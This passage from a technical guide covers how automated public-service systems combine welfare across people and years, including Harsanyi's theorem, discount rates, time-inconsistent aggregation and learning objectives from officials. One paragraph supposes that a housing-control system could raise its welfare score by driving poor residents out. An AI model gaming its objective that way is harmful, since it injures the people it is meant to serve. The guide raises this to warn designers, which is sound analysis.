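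Each formula relies on some comparisons between people and ignores others. Berdoz and Wattenhofer set out which comparisons each formula relies on, as does *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a guide for engineers who automate public services. Both draw on theorems that economists proved around 1980. The theorems require that an outcome better for everybody ranks higher, that the ranking of two outcomes depends only on people's welfare in those two, and that everybody counts equally.

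| Comparisons the evidence supports | Formulas that remain |
|---|---|
| None between people, only each person's own ranking or own scale | None |
| Who is worse off than whom | Minimum |
| Whose gain is larger | Sum or average |
| Both who is worse off and whose gain is larger | Average, minimum, or a mixture of the two |
| How many times better off one person is than another | Any power mean, including the geometric mean |

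The first row includes Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, so voting methods that use only rankings have to give up one of the requirements. The second row needs an extra assumption to single out the minimum, because comparing levels would also permit a formula that uses only the median person's welfare. One assumption that suffices is that a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one never makes society worse off if it is small enough to leave their order unchanged.

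Stretching everyone's scale to run from their worst option to their best doesn't solve the problem, because, as Hall and colleagues show, the ranking of two options then depends on a third. In their example, two options tie until people change their ratings of an option that nobody is going to choose, which moves one of the two ahead. Minimising inequality doesn't work either. On the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, costs of 3 and 3 for two people are better than costs of 1 and 2, even though 3 and 3 leaves both people worse off.

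If the agency can name a benchmark outcome, such as "no service at all", a more promising approach is to measure each person's gain over that outcome and maximise the product of the gains. The resulting ranking of options depends on the benchmark, but it does not change if one person's scale is stretched or shifted.

Hall and colleagues apply this to households with solar panels whose output a grid operator has to cut. If every household loses the same from each lost unit, the operator should minimise the total cut. If the operator can tell only who suffers most, it should minimise the largest cut. If nobody can compare one household's losses with another's, it should maximise the product of the amounts that households may still deliver. Hall and colleagues advise designers to decide which comparisons they can justify, derive the formula from them, and publish both. This seems better than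 choosing a formula because it is familiar, though people may then argue about which losses can be compared instead of which formula to use.

In *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal and Gan (2023) give another argument for the product. They prove that it is the only measure of people's expected totals over a whole run that satisfies four axioms. Under the decisive axiom, a comparison of two decision rules depends only on the ratio between each person's totals under those rules. Anyone who thinks that one person's gain can be compared directly with another's has no reason to accept that axiom, so this result gives them no reason to favour the product. Mandal and Gan also prove that maximising the product gives each of $n$ people at least $1/n$ of what that person would get under the rule that maximises the minimum. This guarantees each of three districts a third of that amount, but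 each of a million citizens only a millionth, which is almost no protection.

Many economists reject all comparisons of welfare between people. Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* defends them, partly with Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness, the smallest improvement a person can notice. But counting every such increment equally is an ethical decision. In practice, agencies often add up something they can observe, such as minutes of waiting time. The total measures welfare only if a minute matters equally to everyone.

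### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi argued that anyone who accepts a few modest-looking assumptions must combine people's welfare by adding up their utilities. His proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but later writers repaired it.

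The theorem is about lotteries, meaning options whose results depend on chance, for a fixed population. Its assumptions, as stated by Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, are these:

- Each person's ranking of lotteries obeys expected utility theory. That is, one can assign utility numbers to outcomes so that a lottery ranks higher exactly when its probability-weighted average utility is higher.
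- The overall ranking, by which society judges lotteries, obeys expected utility theory too.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the *ex ante Pareto principle*, "ex ante" because it applies before anyone knows how chance will turn out.

The conclusion is that the overall ranking follows a weighted sum, $V = \sum_i w_i u_i$, with positive weights.

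Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs little more than coin tosses. Take two citizens and set the utility of each one's worst result at 0. Let $V(a,b)$ be the overall value when one has utility $a$ and the other $b$, with $V(0,0) = 0$. Suppose a coin toss decides whether both citizens get their good results or both get their worst. Now suppose instead that the toss decides which of them gets a good result while the other gets the worst. Each citizen faces the same even chance in both cases, so by the Pareto principle the two lotteries are equally good:

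$$\tfrac12 V(a,b) + \tfrac12 V(0,0) = \tfrac12 V(a,0) + \tfrac12 V(0,b).$$

Therefore $V(a,b) = V(a,0) + V(0,b)$. When only one citizen's outcome varies, overall value must follow that citizen's utility, so $V(a,0) = w_1 a$ and $V(0,b) = w_2 b$, which gives the weighted sum. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that small violations of the Pareto principle still lead to something close to a weighted sum.

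Harsanyi's assumptions do not determine the weights on citizens' utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary, so one can double a person's numbers and halve their weight without changing the weighted sum. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (2018) adds that the weights may not be unique without a further condition. A government that accepts the theorem still has to decide how much each citizen's scale should count.

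Someone who values equality can reject the step in the proof that treats the two coin tosses as equally good. If the good results are equal, the joint toss always leaves the citizens equally well off, while the other toss always leaves one better off. Greaves also reports a different objection to the Pareto principle. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont argue that people are authorities on their own tastes but not on matters of fact. For example, two districts might both support a gamble because each wrongly believes it will win.

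Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the assumption that the overall ranking follows expected utility theory. Suppose a hospital has one bed and two equally needy patients. Giving the bed to either patient is equally good, so expected utility theory implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving it to the first patient. Many people think the toss is fairer. Harsanyi replied that those who act for society must meet higher standards of rationality than private individuals. Amartya Sen answered that higher standards need not include this assumption. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023), which leans towards Sen's view, notes that Harsanyi's assumption stops society from being more averse to risk than its members are.

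Sen and John Weymark have also argued that even if the theorem yields a sum, it is not a sum of well-being, because its utility numbers only represent how people rank gambles. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory, so Harsanyi did not confuse two separate quantities. Whoever is right, the theorem only supports adding up numbers derived from rankings of gambles, and a government is more likely to have answers on a ten-point satisfaction scale.

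### Each year or over the whole run

A government that uses the minimum or the geometric mean must also decide whether to apply it to each year's benefits or to the totals over several years. Suppose that each year a ministry can give one of two districts 10 and the other nothing, or give both 4. Alternating between the districts makes the yearly minimum 0 but gives each district 10 over two years. Giving both 4 every year makes the yearly minimum 4 but gives each district only 8 over two years. The ministry should give both 4 if it cares about the worst-off district each year, and alternate if it cares about the lowest total. With a plain sum, the two-year result is 20 for alternating and 16 for equal shares, whether the ministry adds across districts or across years first.

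Chance complicates the choice, because the ministry can apply the minimum to what districts expect or to what they actually get. Hall and colleagues compare the four possibilities in a version of this example that uses costs. With the ministry's numbers, and yearly figures added over the two years, the scores are:

| Decision rule | Yearly minimum of expected welfare | Expected yearly minimum | Minimum of expected totals | Expected minimum of totals |
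|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give both 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Alternate | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Toss a coin every year | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Toss once for the first turn, then alternate | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The yearly coin toss raises the dispute over Harsanyi's assumptions again. Each district can expect a total of 10 from the toss and would get only 8 from equal shares, so both would choose the toss in advance. But half the time, one district wins twice and the other gets nothing. A ministry that maximises the expected minimum of totals would therefore give each district 4 a year instead. This violates the ex ante Pareto principle, because both districts prefer the toss.

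An objective can add up benefits over the years when people can wait for them, as with road resurfacing, but a minimum for each year is better suited to urgent needs. Extra ambulances next year do not help someone who needs one now.

Judging welfare by each person's total over time also requires the government to keep its promises of later compensation. Hall and colleagues simulate a controller that shares out electricity by planning several steps ahead, carrying out the first step and then planning again. When it applies the worst-off formula to each household's total over the plan, the plan gives one household no energy from the grid in the opening steps and compensates it later. But the controller carries out only the first step of each plan, so the household might never get its compensation. Hall and colleagues describe guaranteeing against this as an open problem.

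### Keeping a record of the past

Suppose the ministry has one more unit to give away and wants the lowest total to be as high as possible. It should give the unit to the second district if the districts have received 10 and 2 so far, and to the first if they have received 2 and 10. The districts' roads and schools could be in the same condition in both cases, so the ministry can't decide from a state that describes only present conditions. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses these totals to show that the best action can depend on history. The paper uses a generalised Gini welfare function, which sorts people from worst off to best off and gives the worst off the largest weight.

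If chance doesn't affect outcomes, the ministry can follow a calendar, favouring one district in odd years and the other in even years. If chance does affect them, for example when a flood destroys what one district received on its turn, the ministry needs a record of past outcomes.

The solution is to put past rewards into the state, as Powell's definition of a state requires. Siddique and colleagues add the vector $R_t$ of everything each person has received before step $t$. If $r_t$ is the vector of what people receive in that step, the new reward is the resulting change in welfare:

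$$\tilde r_t = W(R_t + r_t) - W(R_t).$$

When the rewards are added over the whole run, the intermediate terms cancel and leave $W(R_T) - W(0)$, the welfare of the final totals minus a constant. If $W$ is the minimum, alternating between the districts earns a reward of 0 in the first year and 10 in the second, while giving both districts 4 each year earns a reward of 4 each year. The resulting problem is a *welfare-augmented MDP*, and the Bellman equation applies to it again.

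This covers the expected welfare of realised totals, the last column of the table. Siddique and colleagues present their goal as the welfare of expected totals, which is a different objective. The yearly coin toss scores 5 on expected welfare and 10 on the welfare of expected totals. According to Hall and colleagues, the best rule for expected totals uses only the date and the present state, with no record of past rewards, and a standard optimisation method can find it when welfare is the minimum.

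Hall and colleagues studied a simulated bus company with 13 buses, of which six normally serve a city, three serve a suburb and four are spare. City demand is unusually high on some days. They scored each zone by the waiting time that the spare buses saved, and combined the scores by taking the lower one. Rules based on expected savings gave the two zones nearly equal scores in a typical week, but left a large gap when city demand was high every day. A rule that kept track of past savings greatly reduced the gap in both kinds of week.

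The record needs one extra number per person, which is easy for two zones but impractical for a million citizens. An agency would have to keep totals for groups instead, and could then no longer see who was worst off within each group. It would also have to decide how long to keep entries. Hall and colleagues suggest gradually giving old entries less weight or dropping them, since who received what ten years ago should perhaps not affect decisions now.

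Siddique and colleagues used the augmented MDP to adjust decision rules they had already trained to maximise a plain sum. A second neural network, which receives the running totals, makes the rule more likely to choose actions that help whoever is behind. In a simulation of sea otters and the abalone they eat, the adjusted rules produced the highest minimum populations and a competitive total.

The results were much weaker in a simulation of harvesting several crops, where each crop represents a person. For one training algorithm, the adjustment raised the worst-off crop's reward only from 0.01 to 0.03, while the total rose from 700 to 804. Training the rule on the Gini formula from the start raised the worst-off crop's reward to 52 and reduced the total to 483, but this achieved almost nothing with the other two algorithms. One likely reason the adjustment had so little effect on the worst-off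 crop is that it only reweights the original rule's choices, and that rule had learned to neglect that crop.

### What a welfare function leaves out

All these formulas take only welfare numbers as inputs. Under the conditions that Berdoz and Wattenhofer adopt, any other feature of an outcome can at most break a tie. Suppose each person would be equally well off under either of two audit programmes, but one programme selects people by race. A welfare function ranks the two equally unless the discrimination is counted in somebody's utility.

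Korinek and Balwit (2022) argue in *Aligned with Whom?* that welfare functions usually score consequences and leave out duties that many people consider binding. A designer can add a penalty for breaking a duty, but the size of the penalty is hard to justify, and enough small gains will outweigh it. If the penalty for violating one person's rights is 1,000 points, a gain of 0.01 points for each of 200,000 other people adds up to twice that.

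Korinek and Balwit also object that a welfare function has to rank every pair of options, even those on which citizens have no settled view. They would have AI systems follow only the rankings on which society broadly agrees, and they see rights as a common way of recording such agreement. In an MDP, a designer can enforce a right by removing the actions that violate it before the computer maximises anything. It is still difficult to decide which rights count and what to do when two conflict.

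Welfare scores also leave out how a decision was made. Two families who lose the same benefit may have equal scores even if only one of them had a hearing. Hall and colleagues cite research showing that people's acceptance of an allocation depends on how it was decided as well as on who got what.

Finally, somebody has to decide whose welfare counts. Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed population, and Berdoz and Wattenhofer assume that the same people keep the same utilities throughout. But real policies affect who lives in a place. If the third citizen under programme A moves away, the average of those who remain rises from 6.33 to 9, and the minimum rises from 1 to 9. A system that controls housing could therefore improve either score by driving poor people out. Counting everyone who lived there at the start would remove that incentive, but it would leave out newcomers and children born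 later.

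## Weighing present against future

A government that has chosen a formula for adding up welfare across people must also decide how to add it up across years. Suppose a flood defence would prevent $1 million of damage in 50 years' time. At a discount rate of 1.4 per cent a year, that benefit is worth about $499,000 today. At 4.5 per cent it is worth about $111,000. If the defence costs $300,000, a ministry that uses the lower rate will build it and a ministry that uses the higher rate will not. (A rate of $r$ a year is the same as a discount factor of $1/(1+r)$, so these rates correspond to factors of 0.986 and 0.957.)

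### Choosing a single rate

Economists often start from a formula named after Frank Ramsey:

$$r = \delta + \mu g.$$

Here $\delta$ is the rate of *pure time preference*, which reduces the value of welfare merely because it comes later. Consumption per person grows at rate $g$, and $\mu$ measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. If $\mu = 1$, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. Even a government with $\delta = 0$ would therefore discount money if it expected future people to be richer.

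Most of the ethical dispute is about $\delta$. Ramsey wrote in 1928 that valuing later enjoyments less than earlier ones was ethically indefensible. Nicholas Stern came close to this view in his 2006 review of the economics of climate change. He set $\delta$ at 0.1 per cent to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. With $\mu = 1$ and growth of 1.3 per cent, this gave a discount rate of 1.4 per cent.

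William Nordhaus objected that the rate should match market returns, and his climate modelling has used rates of around 4.5 per cent. On this view, the ministry could invest its $300,000 at 4.5 per cent and hand over about $2.7 million in 50 years, which is much better than preventing $1 million of damage. The argument is strong if somebody actually invests the money and keeps it for the people who would have been flooded, but it fails if the alternative is a tax cut that today's taxpayers spend. Market rates also reflect the choices of people trading on their own behalf, which leaves out people not yet born.

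Britain switched from a market-based discount rate to a welfare-based one in 2003. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets the rate at 3.5 per cent after inflation, made up of 0.5 percentage points for pure time preference, 2 for growth and 1 for catastrophic risk. The rate falls to 3 per cent for years 31 to 75 and 2.5 per cent after that.

Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury, recommend a discount rate that starts at 3 per cent. They set $\delta$ at 0.5 per cent, $\mu$ at 1.25 and growth at 1.5 per cent, then subtract 0.5 percentage points for the risk of economic disasters, which gives 1.875 per cent. They round this to 2, partly because inflation-linked government bonds yield slightly more than 2 per cent, and add 1 percentage point for the risk of a typical project. For projects whose benefits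 come when society is in trouble, such as pandemic preparedness, they recommend 1.5 per cent. Their standard schedule would raise the present value of the flood defence's $1 million from about $197,000 to $251,000. Before the October 2026 budget, WDEZ, an American radio station, reported that the Treasury had said it would cut the rate to 3 per cent.

American guidance has changed more abruptly. The Office of Management and Budget adopted a 2 per cent discount rate for appraising regulations in 2023, but in 2025 the Trump administration restored the 2003 guidance, which uses 3 and 7 per cent. The flood defence's benefit is worth $372,000 at 2 per cent and $34,000 at 7 per cent.

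All these rates apply to money. If a program's reward is a welfare score, the growth term doesn't belong in the discount factor, because the score should already reflect how much people gain from an extra pound. British guidance therefore discounts health at 1.5 per cent instead of the standard 3.5 per cent. A designer who applied the standard rate to welfare scores would be discounting for growth twice.

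### Residents with different discount factors

A single rate also hides disagreement among citizens. Suppose a council can spend its yearly grant on either festivals or road maintenance. One resident cares only about festivals, values each at 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5. Another cares only about maintenance, values a year of it at 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. The numbers come from Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, who uses them for a person torn between play and work. The council adds up the two residents' values for each plan:

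| Plan | Calculation | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Festivals every year | 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Maintenance every year | 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Festival this year, then maintenance | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 | 3.20 |
| Festivals for two years, then maintenance | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.81 × 3.00 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to postpone maintenance by exactly one year, so the council holds a festival. Next year it faces the same choice with the same numbers, so the best plan is again to postpone by one year. If the council recalculates every year, it never repairs a road, and the residents end up with the worst plan in the table.

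The council has learned nothing new and made no arithmetical mistake. Seen from the first year, a festival in the second year is worth 0.25 and maintenance in that year is worth 0.27, so maintenance wins. But when the second year arrives, the festival is worth 0.5 and maintenance 0.3. (Governments can also abandon their plans because the public anticipates them, which is a different problem.)

Pitis proves that this difficulty is general. His theorem makes the following assumptions:

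- Each citizen's ranking of uncertain futures obeys expected utility theory, and so does the council's.
- Each citizen is *dynamically consistent*, and so is the council. Whichever plan for next year onwards ranks higher today will still rank higher once this year's action is over.
- If every citizen is indifferent between two plans, the council is indifferent too.
- The council's method works for any combination of citizens' preferences that are rational in these ways, and each citizen has some influence on the result.

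Harsanyi's theorem shows that if $V$, $V_1$ and $V_2$ are expected utilities, and any two options that are equal under both $V_1$ and $V_2$ are also equal under $V$, then $V$ is a weighted sum, $V = w_1V_1 + w_2V_2$. Dynamic consistency gives the value function the form of the Bellman equation, in which value is the current reward plus discounted future value.

Now compare two plans that start with the same action. This year's rewards are the same and cancel out. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the differences between the plans for each citizen, as valued from next year. The council can discount each citizen's difference and then add them up, or it can add them up and then apply its own discount factor $\gamma$. Both methods must give the same answer:

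$$w_1\gamma_1D_1 + w_2\gamma_2D_2 = \gamma\,(w_1D_1 + w_2D_2).$$

If the second citizen is indifferent between the plans, $D_2 = 0$ and so $\gamma = \gamma_1$. If the first citizen is indifferent instead, $\gamma = \gamma_2$. Randomizing between plans can produce both kinds of pair, so the assumptions can all be true only if $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2$.

Therefore, when citizens' discount factors differ, no fixed reward per step with a single discount factor can represent them all consistently. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) argues that even one rational person's discount factor may vary with the state and the action. Letting the council's discount factor vary in this way doesn't help, because the proof applies to each state and action separately.

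### Present bias and voting

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, reach a similar result without lotteries. They show that if a formula respects unanimous preferences and ranks plans the same way regardless of when they start, it must use one citizen's discount factor and ignore everyone whose factor differs.

A weighted sum of citizens' values produces *present bias*, greater impatience about the near future than about the distant future. Suppose two people with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 must choose between 10 each now and 15 each a year later. The discounted totals are 20 and 19.5, so they take the 10. If both options are delayed by another year, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait for the 15. The patient person has more influence over distant choices because the impatient person's values shrink faster.

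Britain's falling schedule can cause the same reversal. The current rate between years 39 and 40 is 3 per cent, so £103.20 in 40 years is better than £100 in 39 years. Fifteen years later, the payments are 24 and 25 years away and the rate is 3.5 per cent, so the earlier payment is better. Freeman and Groom justify a falling rate by citing uncertainty about growth. Officials who have learned more about growth have a good reason to change their minds, but the schedule would change the decision even if they had learned nothing.

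Voting doesn't solve the problem either. Jackson and Yariv give an example with three voters, whose discount factors are 0, 0.5 and 1. With round numbers, it looks like this:

| Plan | Benefits in years 1, 2 and 3 | Value at factor 0 | Value at factor 0.5 | Value at factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| Y | 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| Z | 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

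Majorities prefer Y to X, Z to Y, and X to Z, so the voter with the middle discount factor does not decide the outcome.

Jackson and Yariv also ran a laboratory experiment (*Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, 2014). Each of 60 subjects made choices that determined payments to other people, whose discount factors the experimenters had set. In one pair of choices, the two recipients' factors were 0.2 and 0.9. An immediate payment was worth 105 to each of them, and a larger, later payment was worth 32 to the first and 144 to the second. When both payments were delayed by one period, the earlier one was worth 21 and 95, and the later one 6 and 130. More than a third of the subjects chose the earlier payment in the first case and the later one in the second. Over all such pairs, three quarters of the subjects were present-biased and only one subject was consistent.

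Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, argue that this experiment does not test whether people stick to their plans, because the subjects never returned to a choice after time had passed. They only ranked options differently when both were further away, as anyone who adds up these values would. Millner and Heal also point out that Jackson and Yariv's theorem assumes that society uses the same formula every year. If the formula can change with the date, a government can take account of everyone's discount factor and still keep to its plan.

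### What each way out costs

The council can keep to its plan if it multiplies each resident's weight by that resident's discount factor every year. After the first festival, the weights are 0.5 and 0.9. Another festival is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and maintenance is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the council repairs the roads that year and every year after. The reward now depends on history, but Pitis shows that the state needs only one extra number per objective, much like the running totals in the previous section.

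The drawback is that impatient residents lose their influence. After ten years, the maintenance supporter has 357 times the weight of the festival supporter. Millner and Heal defend such weights with a story about twins who inherit equal shares of a fortune. Ada spends hers quickly while Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who had kept the twins' weights equal would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada, which most people would consider unfair. The defence works when the same people are present throughout and the impatient ones have already had their benefits. It is much weaker for a town whose residents change, because a newcomer who likes festivals would have almost no say despite never having enjoyed one of the town's festivals.

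One compromise is *commitment* for a limited time. The council could bind itself for, say, ten years and then reset the weights, which would give the town one festival per decade. Pitis prefers a gradual version that he calls historical discounting. Each year's weights combine a share $\eta$ of the inherited weights with a share $1-\eta$ of residents' current weights.

In his simulation, adapted here to the council, residents gradually lose interest in yearly festivals and come to want one every ten years. With $\eta = 0.9$, the council holds a festival, maintains the roads for 14 years and then holds a festival every ten years. By the first year's standards, this plan is worth 3.105, close to the maximum of 3.200. With $\eta = 0$, the council starts with five festivals in a row, and its plan is worth 2.635 by the same standards. But somebody has to choose $\eta$, and a later council has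 to follow the weights it inherits even when its own voters would prefer a festival.

Governments usually impose one social discount rate, which makes a weighted sum consistent but can lead to a choice that every citizen opposes. In the voting example, suppose the only citizens are those with discount factors of 0 and 1. Both prefer Y to X, but a government that imposes a factor of 0.5 chooses X.

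An imposed rate makes the council consistent, but can also lead it to choose the plan that scores lowest by the residents' own valuations. If the council applies 0.9 to both residents and leaves the yearly values unchanged, festivals are worth 0.5 a year and maintenance 0.3, so it holds festivals for ever, which is the lowest-scoring plan. To avoid this, it would have to rescale the yearly values when it changes the rate, which requires another judgement about how much each resident's interests count.

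Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, propose averaging dates instead of values. Their method is for a single benefit that arrives at an uncertain time $T$, such as the opening of a hospital. For a citizen with discount rate $r_i$, the *certainty equivalent* is the fixed date that would be just as good:

$$T_i^* = -\frac{1}{r_i} \ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r_iT}\right].$$

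Suppose the hospital will open either immediately or in 20 years, with equal probability. A citizen with a discount rate of 10 per cent finds this as good as a certain wait of 5.7 years, and one with a rate of 1 per cent finds it as good as a certain wait of 9.5 years. The average is 7.6 years, so the government prefers the gamble to a hospital that will certainly open in eight years. If both options are delayed by 50 years, every figure rises by 50 and the ranking stays the same. A government that instead added up the citizens' discounted values would choose the gamble without the delay but the certain date with it.

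A monotone additive statistic summarizes an uncertain quantity. It never falls when the quantity becomes larger, and its value for a sum of independent quantities is the sum of its values for each. Mu and colleagues prove that, if citizens all value the benefit itself in the same way, a social ranking based on such a statistic respects unanimous preferences exactly when it averages the citizens' certainty equivalents. The method violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which requires that mixing two options with the same third option never changes which is better. A more practical limitation is that the method covers only one benefit at one date, so the council can't use it to decide how to spend a grant every year.

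### People who are not yet born

People not yet born cannot report their discount factors. Millner and Heal discuss a country that finds enough oil to last for generations. The country could plan its use of the oil with a social welfare function that adds up everyone's lifetime welfare, including that of people born later. This plan would be consistent, but today's citizens would have to set aside their own opinions about how much future generations matter. Millner and Heal think it more likely that each generation will follow its own opinions and revise the plan it inherited.

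Any positive $\delta$ gives later people less weight. At the British figure of 0.5 per cent, the welfare of someone living 125 years from now counts for 54 per cent as much as the same welfare today, and at Stern's 0.1 per cent it counts for 88 per cent. This lower weight is not unfair to anyone if $\delta$ reflects only the probability that nobody will be alive to benefit. A larger figure is hard to justify by the impatience of people alive now, because impatience about one's own life has little bearing on what one owes to others.

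Setting $\delta$ to zero creates a different difficulty when there is no final generation. Pitis notes that it is impossible both to treat all generations equally and to approve of every change that benefits someone and harms nobody. Suppose a plan gives 1 to odd-numbered generations and 0 to even-numbered ones, and a new plan would raise the second generation to 1. The new plan benefits the second generation and harms nobody. But both plans give 1 to infinitely many generations and 0 to infinitely many others, so one is a reshuffling of the other, and equal treatment implies that they are equally good. A fixed end date avoids this problem but gives no weight to anyone who lives later. Since 2018, HM Treasury has limited its present-value calculations to 125 years.

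Freeman and Groom recommend that appraisals of projects affecting several generations also show the undiscounted benefits and costs for each period, so that officials can discuss fairness separately. These figures help a minister who reads the appraisal, but a program that maximises a formula takes account only of what the formula includes. The program's designers could instead add a constraint, such as a minimum condition in which each generation must leave its roads and bridges. The constraint would protect later users whatever the discount factor, though people alive today would still have to choose the minimum.

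## Learning the objective from officials

The weights, exponents and discount factors in an objective set trade-offs that officials already make, so officials are an obvious source for these values. A designer can ask them what they prefer, infer their preferences from their past decisions, or have a language model turn their written requests into code.

### Asking for trade-offs

Ragnar Frisch and Jan Tinbergen, who shared the first Nobel prize in economics in 1969, worked out the theory behind the first approach around 1950. Don (2004), in *How econometric models help policy makers*, summarises it as one problem:

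$$\max_x\ W(y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad y = f(x, z).$$

The government controls the instruments $x$, such as tax rates, but not the outside conditions $z$. The model $f$ predicts the outcomes $y$, such as unemployment and inflation, and the preference function $W$ scores them.

Tinbergen doubted that anybody could write $W$ down. He suggested that ministers name fixed targets, such as 3 per cent unemployment and 2 per cent inflation, and that economists then solve for the instruments that achieve them. This generally requires at least as many instruments as targets, and when a government can't hit every target, the list doesn't tell it which one to miss. A quadratic loss, the form associated with Henri Theil, does:

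$$L = \sum_i a_i\,(y_i - y_i^*)^2.$$

Here $y_i^*$ is the target for outcome $i$, and the weight $a_i$ sets how much a miss matters. Theil proved that under certain conditions a government with such a loss can plan as if its forecasts were certain. The main case is when chance only adds an unpredictable amount to each outcome, which raises the expected loss equally for every plan. But a quadratic loss penalizes unemployment one point below target as much as unemployment one point above it. Don objects that policymakers get into more trouble over setbacks than over windfalls.

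Frisch thought that officials could supply $W$ if economists asked the right questions. He explained his method in a lecture recorded by the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, and said he had developed it partly through conversations with politicians, including Nehru and Nasser. The economist starts with a guess at $W$, refines it in interviews, computes the best path for the economy under the refined $W$ and shows it to the politicians. If they dislike the path, the economist adjusts $W$ and tries again.

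Each interview question offers two packages. The example below uses the ranges from one of Frisch's interviews, but the answers are invented.

| First package | Second package | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 unemployed, prices up 7% | 23,000 unemployed, prices up 2% | First |
| 16,500 unemployed, prices up 7% | 23,000 unemployed, prices up 2% | Second |
| 13,250 unemployed, prices up 7% | 23,000 unemployed, prices up 2% | First |
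| 14,875 unemployed, prices up 7% | 23,000 unemployed, prices up 2% | Can't decide |

Only one number changes, and each new value is halfway between one that was too high and one that was too low. At the end, 8,125 fewer unemployed people make up for 5 points of inflation, or about 1,600 people per point. Frisch told respondents to ignore how either package might be achieved, so that their answers would reflect what they wanted rather than their theories of the economy.

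In October 1970 Frisch interviewed a senior official at the Norwegian finance ministry about five variables. The official was willing to give up a percentage point of economic growth to improve the trade balance by only 123 million kroner, when the deficits under discussion ran from 3 to 11 billion. Frisch thought the very large deficit used in the comparison had alarmed the official. He had assumed constant weights, knowing that this was unrealistic over such wide ranges. A program that used this weight in ordinary years would sacrifice far too much growth. The official's answers were fairly consistent, though. The trade-off between unemployment and regional inequality was 0.675 when Frisch asked about it directly, and about 0.72 when he calculated it from the trade-off of each with growth.

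A function whose weights change with conditions needs many more answers. *The Measurement of Quadratic Preference Functions with Small Samples* (Merkies and Nijman, 1981) used a survey in which seven Dutch parties, holding 145 of the 150 seats in the lower house, scored 16 programmes from 0 to 100. Each programme specified five variables, so a full quadratic function had 20 coefficients and a constant, too many to estimate from a party's 16 scores. Merkies and Nijman dropped every interaction, which meant assuming, for example, that a party's dislike of unemployment doesn't depend on inflation. They also used each party's stated ideal as evidence. One party refused to score some unlikely programmes. Another wrote "revolution" instead of a number, and the researchers entered an arbitrary low score.

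Modern methods often keep Frisch's paired questions but allow for mistakes. In his procedure, one careless answer sends all the later questions into the wrong half of the range. The Bradley–Terry model instead assumes that a person prefers A to B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}},$$

where $R$ is the unknown score. If A scores one point more than B, the person chooses A 73 per cent of the time. A computer then finds the scores that best fit all the answers, including the contradictory ones. This handles random slips but not deliberate ones, and Nilson (1981), in *Elections, Referendums, and Public Goods*, discusses examples of politicians who misrepresented their preferences.

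Governments made little use of Frisch's plan. Bjerve (1995) reports in *The influence of Ragnar Frisch on Macroeconomic Planning and Policy in Norway* that the Norwegian government did not apply his models, and that the idea of politicians and experts jointly computing an optimal policy was never realised. Don describes a looser arrangement in the Netherlands, where policymakers propose measures, experts calculate the consequences, and policymakers revise their proposals. This resembles the last stage of Frisch's method, except that nobody writes down $W$. The arrangement works well for advice, but without $W$ a program has no objective to maximise.

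### Inferring an objective from past decisions

*Inverse reinforcement learning* searches for a reward that would make somebody's recorded decisions the best ones, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for the best decision rule. A typical method uses a reward formula with unknown weights. It computes the best rule for a trial set of weights, compares that rule's decisions with the recorded ones, and adjusts the weights until the two match.

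The difficulty is that many objectives can match the same record. Suppose an analyst sees that a highways agency always repairs its bridge when it is poor and never when it is good. A repair costs 5, and the bridge decays as in the earlier example. The agency might have a discount factor of 0.9 and value a year in good condition at 6 more than a year in poor condition. Or it might have a discount factor of 0.5 and value good condition at 8 more. Both objectives recommend exactly what the analyst saw, however many years of records there are. They differ only once repairs cost more:

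| Cost of a repair | Discount factor 0.9, good condition worth 6 more | Discount factor 0.5, good condition worth 8 more |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Repair when poor | Repair when poor |
| 6 | Repair when poor | Never repair |
| 10 | Never repair | Never repair |

The patient agency stops making repairs when their cost passes about 9.8, and the impatient one stops when it passes about 5.3. A program trained on the wrong objective would make the same decisions as the agency until a change such as a higher steel price pushed the cost of repairs above about 5.3.

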